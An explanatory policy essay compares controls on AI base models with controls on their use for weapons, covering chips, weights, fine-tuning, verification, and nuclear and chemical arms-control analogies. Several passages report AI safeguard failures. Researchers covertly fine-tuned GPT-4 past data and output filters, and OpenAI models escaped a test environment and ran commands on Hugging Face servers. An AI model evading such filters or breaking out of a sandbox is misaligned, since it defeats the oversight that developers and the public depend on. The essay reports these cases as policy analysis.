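# Controlling AI base models or controlling their modification and use

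## Where can a rule intervene between a base model and a weapon?

Controls on AI models are legal or technical restrictions on who may build, hold, share, alter or use a large general-purpose AI system. Governments began writing them in the 2020s, partly because a model that a company trains to write software and answer questions can, with some further work, help an army plan missions or steer drones. That work usually starts with a *base model* (also called a foundation model), a large general-purpose model as first trained, before anyone adapts it to a particular task. Adapting a base model costs a small fraction of what training it cost, and the people who adapt it often didn't train it.

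A government can therefore control AI upstream or downstream. *Upstream control* restricts the making, holding, transfer or release of the base model, or the chips that training requires. *Downstream control* restricts modifying the model, building it into a system, or using it for a given purpose. The United States has recently tried upstream control twice. It issued a rule on the export of model weights in January 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In June 2026 it sent the developer Anthropic an order that ended with the company withdrawing its two most advanced models worldwide, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts. The legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires are a form of downstream control.

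### The pathway, stage by stage

The American startup Scout AI has publicly demonstrated most of the steps from a language model to a weapon. OODA Loop reported in April 2026 that the company's system, Fury, builds on existing language models, so Scout AI did not have to train one from scratch. The company intends Fury first for logistics and later for autonomous weapons. In a demonstration that TechSpot described, someone entered a command phrase, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside it) planned the mission and passed parts of it to models about a tenth that size on an off-road vehicle and several drones. One drone then flew into an unarmed truck and set off an explosive charge.

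A rule can first intervene at the hardware stage. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Chip companies sell these processors to cloud providers and AI developers, who install them in data centres. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A rule can forbid the sale of processors or require a licence for it, and customs officers can search for them because they are physical objects.

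A rule can next intervene at the training run. For weeks or months, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. A rule can require the developer to report the run, or forbid runs above a certain size. Lawmakers usually measure size by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in the run, which they treat as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that these thresholds don't cover what happens after training. A smaller model can narrow the gap with a larger one by using more computation on each question.

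The training run produces a file of *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. At first only the developer has one. A rule can prohibit the developer from sending the file abroad or require it to guard the file against theft.

The developer then decides how other people will reach the model. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*. Or it can keep the weights, which makes the model *closed-weight*, and sell *hosted access*, in which customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) to computers that the provider runs. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a customer of a hosted model controls the prompt, the material sent with it and any filters around the call, but not the weights, the updates or what the provider logs.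 A rule at this stage can forbid publishing the weights, or forbid the provider to serve certain customers.

Closed weights sometimes leave the developer's machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3, a closed model, was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Keating (2026), as quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, reports in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that the weights had arrived in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort.

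*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. More developers are involved at this stage. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) use "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another organisation's model, and estimate that there are thousands, from individuals to multinationals. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly held over 900,000 models by then, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. A rule can forbid particular modifications or require the modifier to test the result.

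A language model on its own only produces outputs such as text. To act, it needs *scaffolding*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to carry out a plan. New Atlas reported that Fury's scaffolding turns ordinary language into code for different makes of drone, and that it works with off-the-shelf components and simple cameras instead of radar. A contractor typically holds the scaffolding. A rule can forbid connecting a model to the release of a weapon, or require a license to sell the parts, although licensing is poorly suited to ordinary cameras.

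Fielding means that an armed force accepts the system and installs it where soldiers will use it. A state can refuse to field a weapon that fails its legal review. Fielded systems often have no internet connection, and open-weight models are attractive partly because they can work without one. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes interest among the US military and its contractors in models that they can run offline and customise.

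The last stage is use. Scout AI's chief executive told New Atlas that Fury keeps the human at the centre, but in the truck demonstration no human intervened in real time after the command. Whoever writes a rule about use has to decide which of those descriptions counts. The *end use* of an item is what its final recipient does with it, and an *end-use control* forbids or licenses a transfer because of that purpose or who the recipient is. It therefore concerns the last stage of the route but takes effect earlier, when the item changes hands.

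| Stage | Who holds the control point | What a rule could forbid | Example instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, cloud companies | Unlicensed sale | US chip export licences |
| Training run | Developer, data-centre operator | Unreported or oversized runs | EU AI Act compute threshold |
| Weights | Developer | Transfer abroad, weak security | US rule on closed model weights |
| Release or hosting | Developer, hosting company | Publication, service to some customers | US order of June 2026 |
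| Fine-tuning | Whoever has the weights, or a provider | Some modifications, untested changes | Providers' fine-tuning terms |
| Tools and sensors | Contractor, parts suppliers | Links to weapon release | Military end-use controls |
| Fielding | Armed force | Adoption of an unlawful weapon | Article 36 review |
| Use | Commander, operator | Unlawful attacks, barred purposes | Law of armed conflict, model licences |

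### Why training is dear and copying is cheap

Training is a search for one set of numbers that works. The developer pays for an enormous number of trial adjustments and for the staff who design and supervise them. Copying the numbers afterwards requires none of that work.

The cost of training frontier models has risen steeply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-2 cost $50,000, GPT-3 $2.1 million and GPT-4 $41 million, an increase of about 800 times over two generations. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of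 developing a leading system from scratch, including data and labour, in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how easily a large model can be copied. It was then the largest open-weight model in the world, according to *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026). Its 2.8 trillion parameters are a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on one consumer hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to fetch over a one-gigabit connection. Running the model requires much more hardware, since just loading it takes about twenty data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small contractor can still buy twenty chips, but not a training cluster.

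Adaptation falls between the two, much nearer to copying. Williams and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 study, report that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figure is old and probably understates the cost of ambitious projects today, since leading developers now get much of their improvement from work after the first training run. But it still gives the right order of magnitude for teaching a finished model a narrow new task.

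The same asymmetry makes publication irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that anyone can go on copying and redistributing published weights indefinitely, so a developer that regrets a release cannot recall it. Keeping the weights closed does not fully contain a model's abilities either, because a developer with only hosted access can train a weaker model on its outputs, a technique called *distillation*.

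### Two cases on the line

Sorting rules by what they restrict works better than sorting them by whom they bind. The second approach would count a duty on the company that trained the model as upstream and a duty on its customers as downstream. But Ansari distinguishes four roles (the developer, the deployer who runs the model for others, the end user and the fine-tuner), and a single company can fill all four, which would make it both upstream and downstream.

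With hosted access, the customer uses the model, perhaps for military planning, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. If a government forbids the provider to offer the model to foreigners at all, it restricts release, which is upstream control. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order was of this type. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide the models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. If a government instead tells the provider to refuse requests for help with targeting, it restricts a purpose, which is downstream control, even though the rule applies to the same company and servers.

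Fine-tuning as a service is harder to classify as upstream or downstream. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the extra training on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the altered model while the provider keeps the weights. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits such modifications, grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, according to Williams and colleagues. A ban on fine-tuning for weapons work would be downstream control, because it restricts modification, but an upstream company would have to enforce it by inspecting what customers upload. Such inspection can fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used the API to fine-tune GPT-4 covertly so that it followed harmful instructions, and got past both the checks on their training data and the filters on the model's inputs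 and outputs. If the provider lets the customer take the altered weights away, it is transferring the model, and upstream rules apply again.

### Lawful, enforceable, verifiable

Arguments about all these stages tend to conflate three questions. *Lawfulness* is whether a government has the legal power to issue a rule. *Enforcement* is whether it can make the people and companies within its reach obey. *Verification* is how states check that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it.

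A valid rule can still be hard to enforce. In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, claimed jurisdiction over closed-weight models trained anywhere in the world on chips subject to US control. The law firm Gibson Dunn argued in a client briefing, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), that claims of this kind had exceeded the agency's ability to enforce them abroad. The firm thought it unclear whether foreign developers would even learn of the claim.

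Enforcement against a domestic company is very different. In June 2026 it worked, though crudely. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its domestic ones, so it switched the two models off for everyone, and businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning.

Suppose that the United States had promised the same withdrawal to China in a treaty. Chinese officials could have confirmed from any laptop that the public service had stopped, but not whether Anthropic still ran the models internally or whether a copy was on a classified government computer, as o3 is at Los Alamos. By contrast, anyone can verify that Moonshot published Kimi K3 by downloading it, but the US government has no way to make a Chinese company keep its weights closed.

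Ansari comes closest to measuring the gap between enforcement and verification. The study rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on models in operation, using evidence from four commercial vendors, and finds that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. But this readiness assumes a cooperative deployer and a user of low or medium capability. The study rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement (a second rater scored seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five) and are not based on trial inspections. Even so, the weakness matters for arms control, because the party under inspection would be a state running models on its own computers.

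## What are the arguments for controlling models and for controlling uses?

One argument for upstream control is that if inspectors can't see what a state does with a model on its own computers, the state should be kept from getting the model at all. The best-known advocates of upstream control make a different argument. They worry mainly about terrorists with biological weapons, hackers, and AI systems that escape human control. People who prefer downstream control also mostly have civilian misuse in mind, such as fraud and disinformation. Both sides' arguments need some adjustment before they apply to weapons.

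### The case for controlling the model

An early case for upstream control came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Their white paper had 24 contributors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposed safety standards, registration and perhaps licences for developers of the most capable models. A current version is by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and that lets the government block a dangerous model. Neither work sets the case out as a formal argument, but it comes down to four claims:

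1. Dangerous capability sits mostly in the base model.
2. Few organisations can build a leading base model.
3. Adapting one is cheap and hard to see.
4. A restriction can hold long enough to matter.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that developers can't fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and that testers can't try every task. A dangerous ability may be discovered only after the model has reached many users. Rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement, wouldn't address this risk because they apply only to the users lawmakers anticipated.

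Ansari's point that compute thresholds miss improvements made after training counts against this claim. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered o1-mini, which could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can trace giant training runs, because they need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, and can roughly predict a model's capability from the size of the run. Regulators stand to lose these advantages when improvements come from other sources,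 which are harder to anticipate.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They listed fine-tuning, step-by-step prompting and outside tools as ways to add abilities after release, and asked for rules throughout a model's life. Developers also do much of the work of adding abilities after release themselves. So the objection weakens the case for compute thresholds more than the case for regulating developers.

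Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten firms in the United States that can build such a model. A regulator can identify each of them, but not each of the thousands of developers who modify models. The argument is weaker for foreign developers. Anderljung and colleagues group adversary governments with criminals as "unregulable", and Amodei writes of a "sizable number" of actors who can build powerful AI. Anderljung and colleagues also say that if millions of people could one day afford to build such models, it might make more sense to regulate use and to defend against the dangerous uses.

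One of these few firms is also proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a commentary from the International Center for Law and Economics, complains that a ban on open-weight models would legally protect a few US firms from competition. A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, and Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's models too, but the motive is a good reason to keep the companies from setting the thresholds. Anderljung and colleagues list capture by industry among the risks of their own proposal.

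The claim that adaptation is cheap is the best supported of the four. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites against Meta's terms. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Critics dispute how much this matters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that information is rarely the hard part of an attack. A would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain raw materials, keep cells alive in a laboratory without getting infected, and spread the pathogen. Those steps give the authorities other chances to intervene.

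This is a good argument about amateurs, but it is weaker for an army, which already has explosives, aircraft and test ranges and may lack only the software. For such an army, a capable model could be a *chokepoint*, an input that the weapon needs and few suppliers can provide.

The claim about time has held up least well, because the lag is now much shorter. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly matched a new result within one or two years. Researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. More recently, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report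 from Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, uses the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months.

Advocates of upstream control want more time than that. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which he thought developers could use to greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even this is too little. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would probably also need an international agreement. The group also modelled Amodei's proposed waiting period, in which a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using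 a much stronger model to improve the next one, and found that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

Amodei's answer about China is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises and accepts this answer in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But restrictions can also spur the target to catch up. Stout cites research finding that a 2007 US export rule aimed at China cut imports of the controlled goods in the short term but also led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents.

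The value of a four-month delay depends on what people do with the time. Anderljung and colleagues compare holding back a model to how security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. A few months can be plenty for such a fix. But an army that plans to fly the same drone for ten years loses very little by waiting four months for better software.

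### The case for controlling the use

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the fact that a model lacks information about the situation in which people use its answers. Their main example is *phishing*, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be ordinary, because the harm is in the web page behind the link, to which the model has no access. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The same problem arises with military requests. If a model is asked to plan a route for six drones over a field, it can't distinguish a crop survey from an attack.

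Anderljung and colleagues concede that harm may depend almost entirely on context that is invisible during development. Their co-author Cullen O'Keefe nevertheless wrote a rebuttal to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. They want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children in every context, and they think it reasonable for a developer to refuse all requests for nude images, although some are innocent.

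So the disagreement is largely about how much is lost when a model refuses too much, which varies with the capability. A model that refused all help with making viruses more contagious would inconvenience a few laboratories, but one that refused all help with navigation, image recognition or logistics, the abilities armies want, would be useless to millions of people. The argument from context is therefore stronger for most military uses than for biological weapons, the example that advocates of upstream control usually use.

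Controls on models would burden lawful users, including some who are defending themselves against hackers. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription to a leading closed model can't protect billions of devices, while free models that run locally might. Rules on use can also burden lawful users. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post.

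Amodei makes a similar argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He recommends testing leading models as regulators test aircraft, but worries that heavy regulation of what people do with AI, in medicine for example, will delay the benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer these concerns, because the downstream measures they favour are mostly defences such as email scanners and lists of malicious sites, which require no paperwork from users. They admit that other defences burden society. For instance, people can no longer trust a video just because it looks real.

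Supporters of downstream control also expect capable models to spread whatever governments do. Stout thinks export controls can at best delay the spread, since weights are so easy to copy. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the point to policy more generally. It calls attempts to stop the spread of AI brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, and favours *resilience*, which means spreading defences across society. One reply is that a model hasn't spread if nobody has published or stolen its weights, and the most capable models are still closed.

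Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much danger a release adds to what people can already do. This test is sensible, but its answers go out of date. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated discovery of software flaws. In July 2026, as Stout recounts, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment by exploiting several previously unknown flaws and had run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

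The remaining claim is that authorities can identify and deter people who misuse models. With hosted access, the provider can review an account's past activity. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than getting a model to judge each request as it arrives, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests and sometimes match them to an actual attack. The risk of losing the account or facing prosecution might then deter misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because the companies disclosed so little.

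Stout adds that providers see payments, proxy servers and patterns of queries long before any regulator does. But in one of Stout's own examples, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic identified them only after they had taken a great deal, and it can punish them only by closing the accounts. When someone runs a downloaded model on private computers, no provider is there to monitor them.

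### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company that develops the models. For example, they suggest a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. A company above that threshold would have duties that apply to its activities as a whole. The lightest version would make it disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities it finds. The heaviest would resemble the supervision of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection. They don't choose between these versions.

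Ball and Ramakrishnan base their approach on bank regulation because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so US law regulates many financial institutions as institutions. A medicine doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. An AI company can cause serious harm by failing to guard a secret training method or to vet its staff, and a rule about models doesn't cover either failure. A company-wide rule also doesn't have to settle when an altered model counts as a new one, because the developer could report at fixed intervals on everything it trains, stores or runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against rules that apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability, because developers would then have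 a reason not to look for such abilities.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and that with so few candidates the trick would be obvious. They have no very good answer for dangerous models from developers below the threshold. They concede that if these became common, company regulation would still be necessary but might not be enough. This is a serious gap for weapons. A contractor that adapts someone else's model for a drone spends far less than $1 billion on AI research, so the rule would not cover it.

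In practice the approaches overlap. Amodei wants both evaluators inside each developer, who would supervise the company, and testing of models. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind every leading developer. Three states have passed laws requiring such developers to have safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

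### When the suspected violator is a state

Deterrence requires someone who can detect a violation and someone willing to punish it. When a fraudster uses a hosted model, the provider can detect the fraud and a prosecutor can punish it. If a country's own armed forces break a rule on military AI, the prosecutor works for the same government and may be unwilling to act. The provider may also see nothing, because when a model runs on a classified network, as o3 does at Los Alamos, the company can monitor it only as far as the government allows.

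Governments still have some deterrents. They can prosecute a contractor who sells a system to the wrong customer, and they can threaten foreign companies, as the US Treasury Secretary did in July 2026 when he raised the possibility of sanctions over the alleged copying of American models. But Stout notes that putting a company on the US export blacklist doesn't stop anyone from downloading a model it has published, and a foreign defence ministry that runs such a model has no account for the company to close.

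Automation may weaken the deterrence that already exists inside armies. In his June essay, Amodei points out that trained soldiers are more likely than automated drones to object to an unlawful order. He also says that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI. He proposes making autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders, for instance by giving a court or a legal review panel an "off switch". This might work where courts are independent and the army obeys them. It would not stop a foreign army, and a government that intended to break the law would have a strong reason to build weapons without an off switch.

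Upstream control has the same problem. A government can use it to keep models from foreign armies, at least for some months, but it also decides what its own army gets. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block models over four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three), and ordinary military use isn't among them. Anderljung and colleagues warned that governments could abuse a power to restrict models. According to ARI, the Trump administration now regularly prevents the release of leading models on criteria it hasn't specified. That practice doesn't stop the government from using the withheld models itself.

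Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that governments can broadly regulate how people apply AI within their own countries, whereas compliance with rules on developing leading models is hard to verify. Military use is an application of AI, but it raises a similar verification problem because the user is a state, and other states would have to check whether it was following the rules.

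## Why do control regimes target the scarcest input?

Nuclear inspectors check whether governments are cheating mostly by counting their *fissile material*, plutonium or uranium of a kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Every nuclear weapon needs this material, and it is very hard to make. If inspectors can account for all of it, they don't have to work out what a government intends. Advocates of controls on AI chips and model weights often borrow this reasoning, but it depends on properties of plutonium that software lacks.

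### Counting plutonium

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). A government that wants a bomb must either raise that share (enrichment) or run a reactor and separate plutonium from the used fuel (reprocessing). Both routes require specialised industrial plants.

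The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its work around a *significant quantity*. Its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more). For uranium below 20%, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the material needs further enrichment first.

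At each plant, inspectors try to establish that no significant quantity of nuclear material has gone missing over an accounting period, all at once or a little at a time. How quickly they need to notice a loss depends on how fast a government could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

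Critics think the IAEA's significant quantities are set too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. If so, a government could divert enough plutonium for several bombs before the total reached one significant quantity.

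Both sides of that dispute measure the controlled material in kilograms, which isn't a useful way to measure a trained model. Each additional bomb needs more plutonium, but one drone's software can be copied to another.

### Banning a purpose and inspecting a list

Counting works less well for chemicals. Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, and all three are now ingredients in ordinary commercial products. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans toxic chemicals by purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and riot control by police, so a waterworks can legally hold chlorine that would be a chemical weapon in an artillery shell.

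Inspectors can't visit every waterworks, so the treaty adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and don't define chemical weapons. Chlorine isn't on any of them. Schedule 1 is for dangerous chemicals with little or no permitted use. One criterion for Schedule 2 is that industry doesn't make the chemical in large commercial quantities, whereas Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk. In Britain, a site that expects to produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare it in advance, according to the UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) includes 2,236 scheduled chemicals that governments declared between 1997 and the end of 2023.

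In the terms used for AI, the convention combines a downstream ban with upstream inspection. A base model is more like chlorine than plutonium, since nearly all of its use is civilian and companies make it to sell. A treaty on military AI could copy the chemical approach by banning certain uses and listing the models or facilities that inspectors may examine. But AI inspectors would lack one of the best clues that chemical inspectors have, which is a stock of poison far larger than a factory's declared business needs, because a legitimate user and a weapons builder would hold exactly the same model file.

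### What makes a good chokepoint

An input is a good chokepoint if the weapon requires it, it is scarce, and few suppliers can provide it. Inspectors must also be able to detect it. It should also be consumed when used, or at least be impossible to copy.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which makes the case for governing AI through chips, uses a similar list: whether an authority can detect an input, exclude people from it and measure it, and whether a few suppliers dominate. The paper rates chips high on all four, trained models high only for their small number of suppliers, and data, algorithms and expertise high on none. In the table below, the columns on suppliers and detection follow the paper, and the others are rough judgements.

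| Input | Necessary | Scarce | Few suppliers | Detectable | Hard to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | For training; only a few for running a model | High | High | High | High |
| Model weights | Some model, not always the best | High until published | High | Low | Low |
| Training data | Yes | Low, except for military recordings | Low | Low | Low |
| Expertise | Yes | High at the frontier | Medium | Medium | Medium |

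Chips are well suited to control because they are so difficult to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A cluster big enough to train a leading model is also hard to hide. According to *Computing Power*, such clusters could already draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes in 2024. And while one developer is using a chip's processing time, nobody else can use it.

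The US government deliberately targeted scarce inputs when it began restricting chip exports to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security picked four chokepoints where the United States and its allies had a large technical lead: the chips, the machines that make them, parts for those machines, and the design software. Gibson Dunn reports that a leading reason for the controls was China's use of AI for military modernisation and surveillance. The researcher Haydn Belfield, as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), called the controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips.

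But training a model doesn't use up chips the way building a bomb uses up plutonium, so a government that smuggles in a cluster once can train on it for years. Chips also matter much less after training, since running a model takes far fewer of them. An army that gets hold of a finished model doesn't need a training cluster, whereas every plutonium bomb needs its own supply of the metal.

Weights are easy to copy, which undermines their other ratings. The few developers of leading models are the only suppliers until one copy gets out, and then anyone who has the file can supply it. Deleting a model doesn't restore the scarcity either. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, as well as versions saved during training, and that no one knows how to prove to another government that all of them are gone.

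Training data has the same weakness, and most of it was never scarce. Expertise is a more promising target. Barnett thinks so few people can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers move abroad and teach others, and free societies rightly limit how far a state can control what its scientists do.

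### The cheapest route

IAEA analysts map a country's plausible *acquisition paths* rather than looking at one input in isolation. Each path is a sequence of steps by which the country could get one significant quantity of nuclear material in a form suitable for a weapon. In one example from the IAEA's glossary, a country diverts used fuel, secretly separates the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at a hidden one. Blocking that path would do little good if the country could easily take another.

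The same idea gives a simple model of AI controls. Suppose an army needs a model with capability of at least *Q*. Each route *r* costs *c*ᵣ and produces a model with capability *q*ᵣ. The army's cost is then that of the cheapest route that is good enough:

*C* = min { *c*ᵣ : *q*ᵣ ≥ *Q* }

A control on one route makes the army pay more only if it raises the cost of the cheapest route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model alone costs 1,000, adapting closed weights (stolen or bought) costs 50, and adapting open weights costs 10. Now suppose better security and export rules raise the cost of the closed route from 50 to 500.

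| | Army's cost before | Army's cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Open model is good enough | 10 | 10 |
| Open model is not good enough | 50 | 500 |

The control raises the cost tenfold if the open model isn't good enough. Otherwise it changes nothing, because the army was never going to use the closed model.

In this model, controls on chips and weights also depend on each other. Raising the cost of closed weights above 1,000 has no further effect, because the army would train its own model instead. If chip controls triple the cost of training to 3,000 but closed weights still cost 500, the army still pays 500. Chip controls matter only once the weights are guarded well enough to cost more than 1,000. Overlooked routes can also weaken the controls. If the army could distil a closed model through hosted access for 100, and the result was good enough, guarding the weights would only double its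 cost.

Even a tenfold increase in cost stops only an army whose budget lies between the old cost and the new one. A militia with 200 to spend would give up, but a major power with 10,000 would pay the new cost of 500. This is one reason upstream controls seem more effective against terrorists and small states than against the countries that buy most of the world's weapons. The model leaves out time and visibility, however, and a control might still be worth having if it pushed a major power onto a slower route, or one that other governments could see.

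Costs also fall over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the whole cost of training alone fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would drop from 1,000 to 37 in three years, which is less than it originally cost to adapt closed weights. Real costs probably fall more slowly because they include staff and data, but a fixed *Q* still gets steadily easier to reach.

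So a lot depends on whether *Q* stays fixed. *Computing Power* describes this as the difference between absolute and relative capability. An army that wants a drone to recognise a tank needs a certain level of skill, and once open models reach it, controls on better models are irrelevant. Such a task may not need a large general model. AlphaFold 2, for example, did better than people at its one narrow task with about a hundredth of the computation that went into GPT-4. But an army that wants to find flaws in enemy software before the enemy repairs them has to keep up with the best model on the other side, so its *Q* rises with the frontier, and an open model some months behind may never be good enough.

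### How scarce are the chips?

The research group Epoch AI has examined Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The researchers counted the cooling units on the buildings in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were there.

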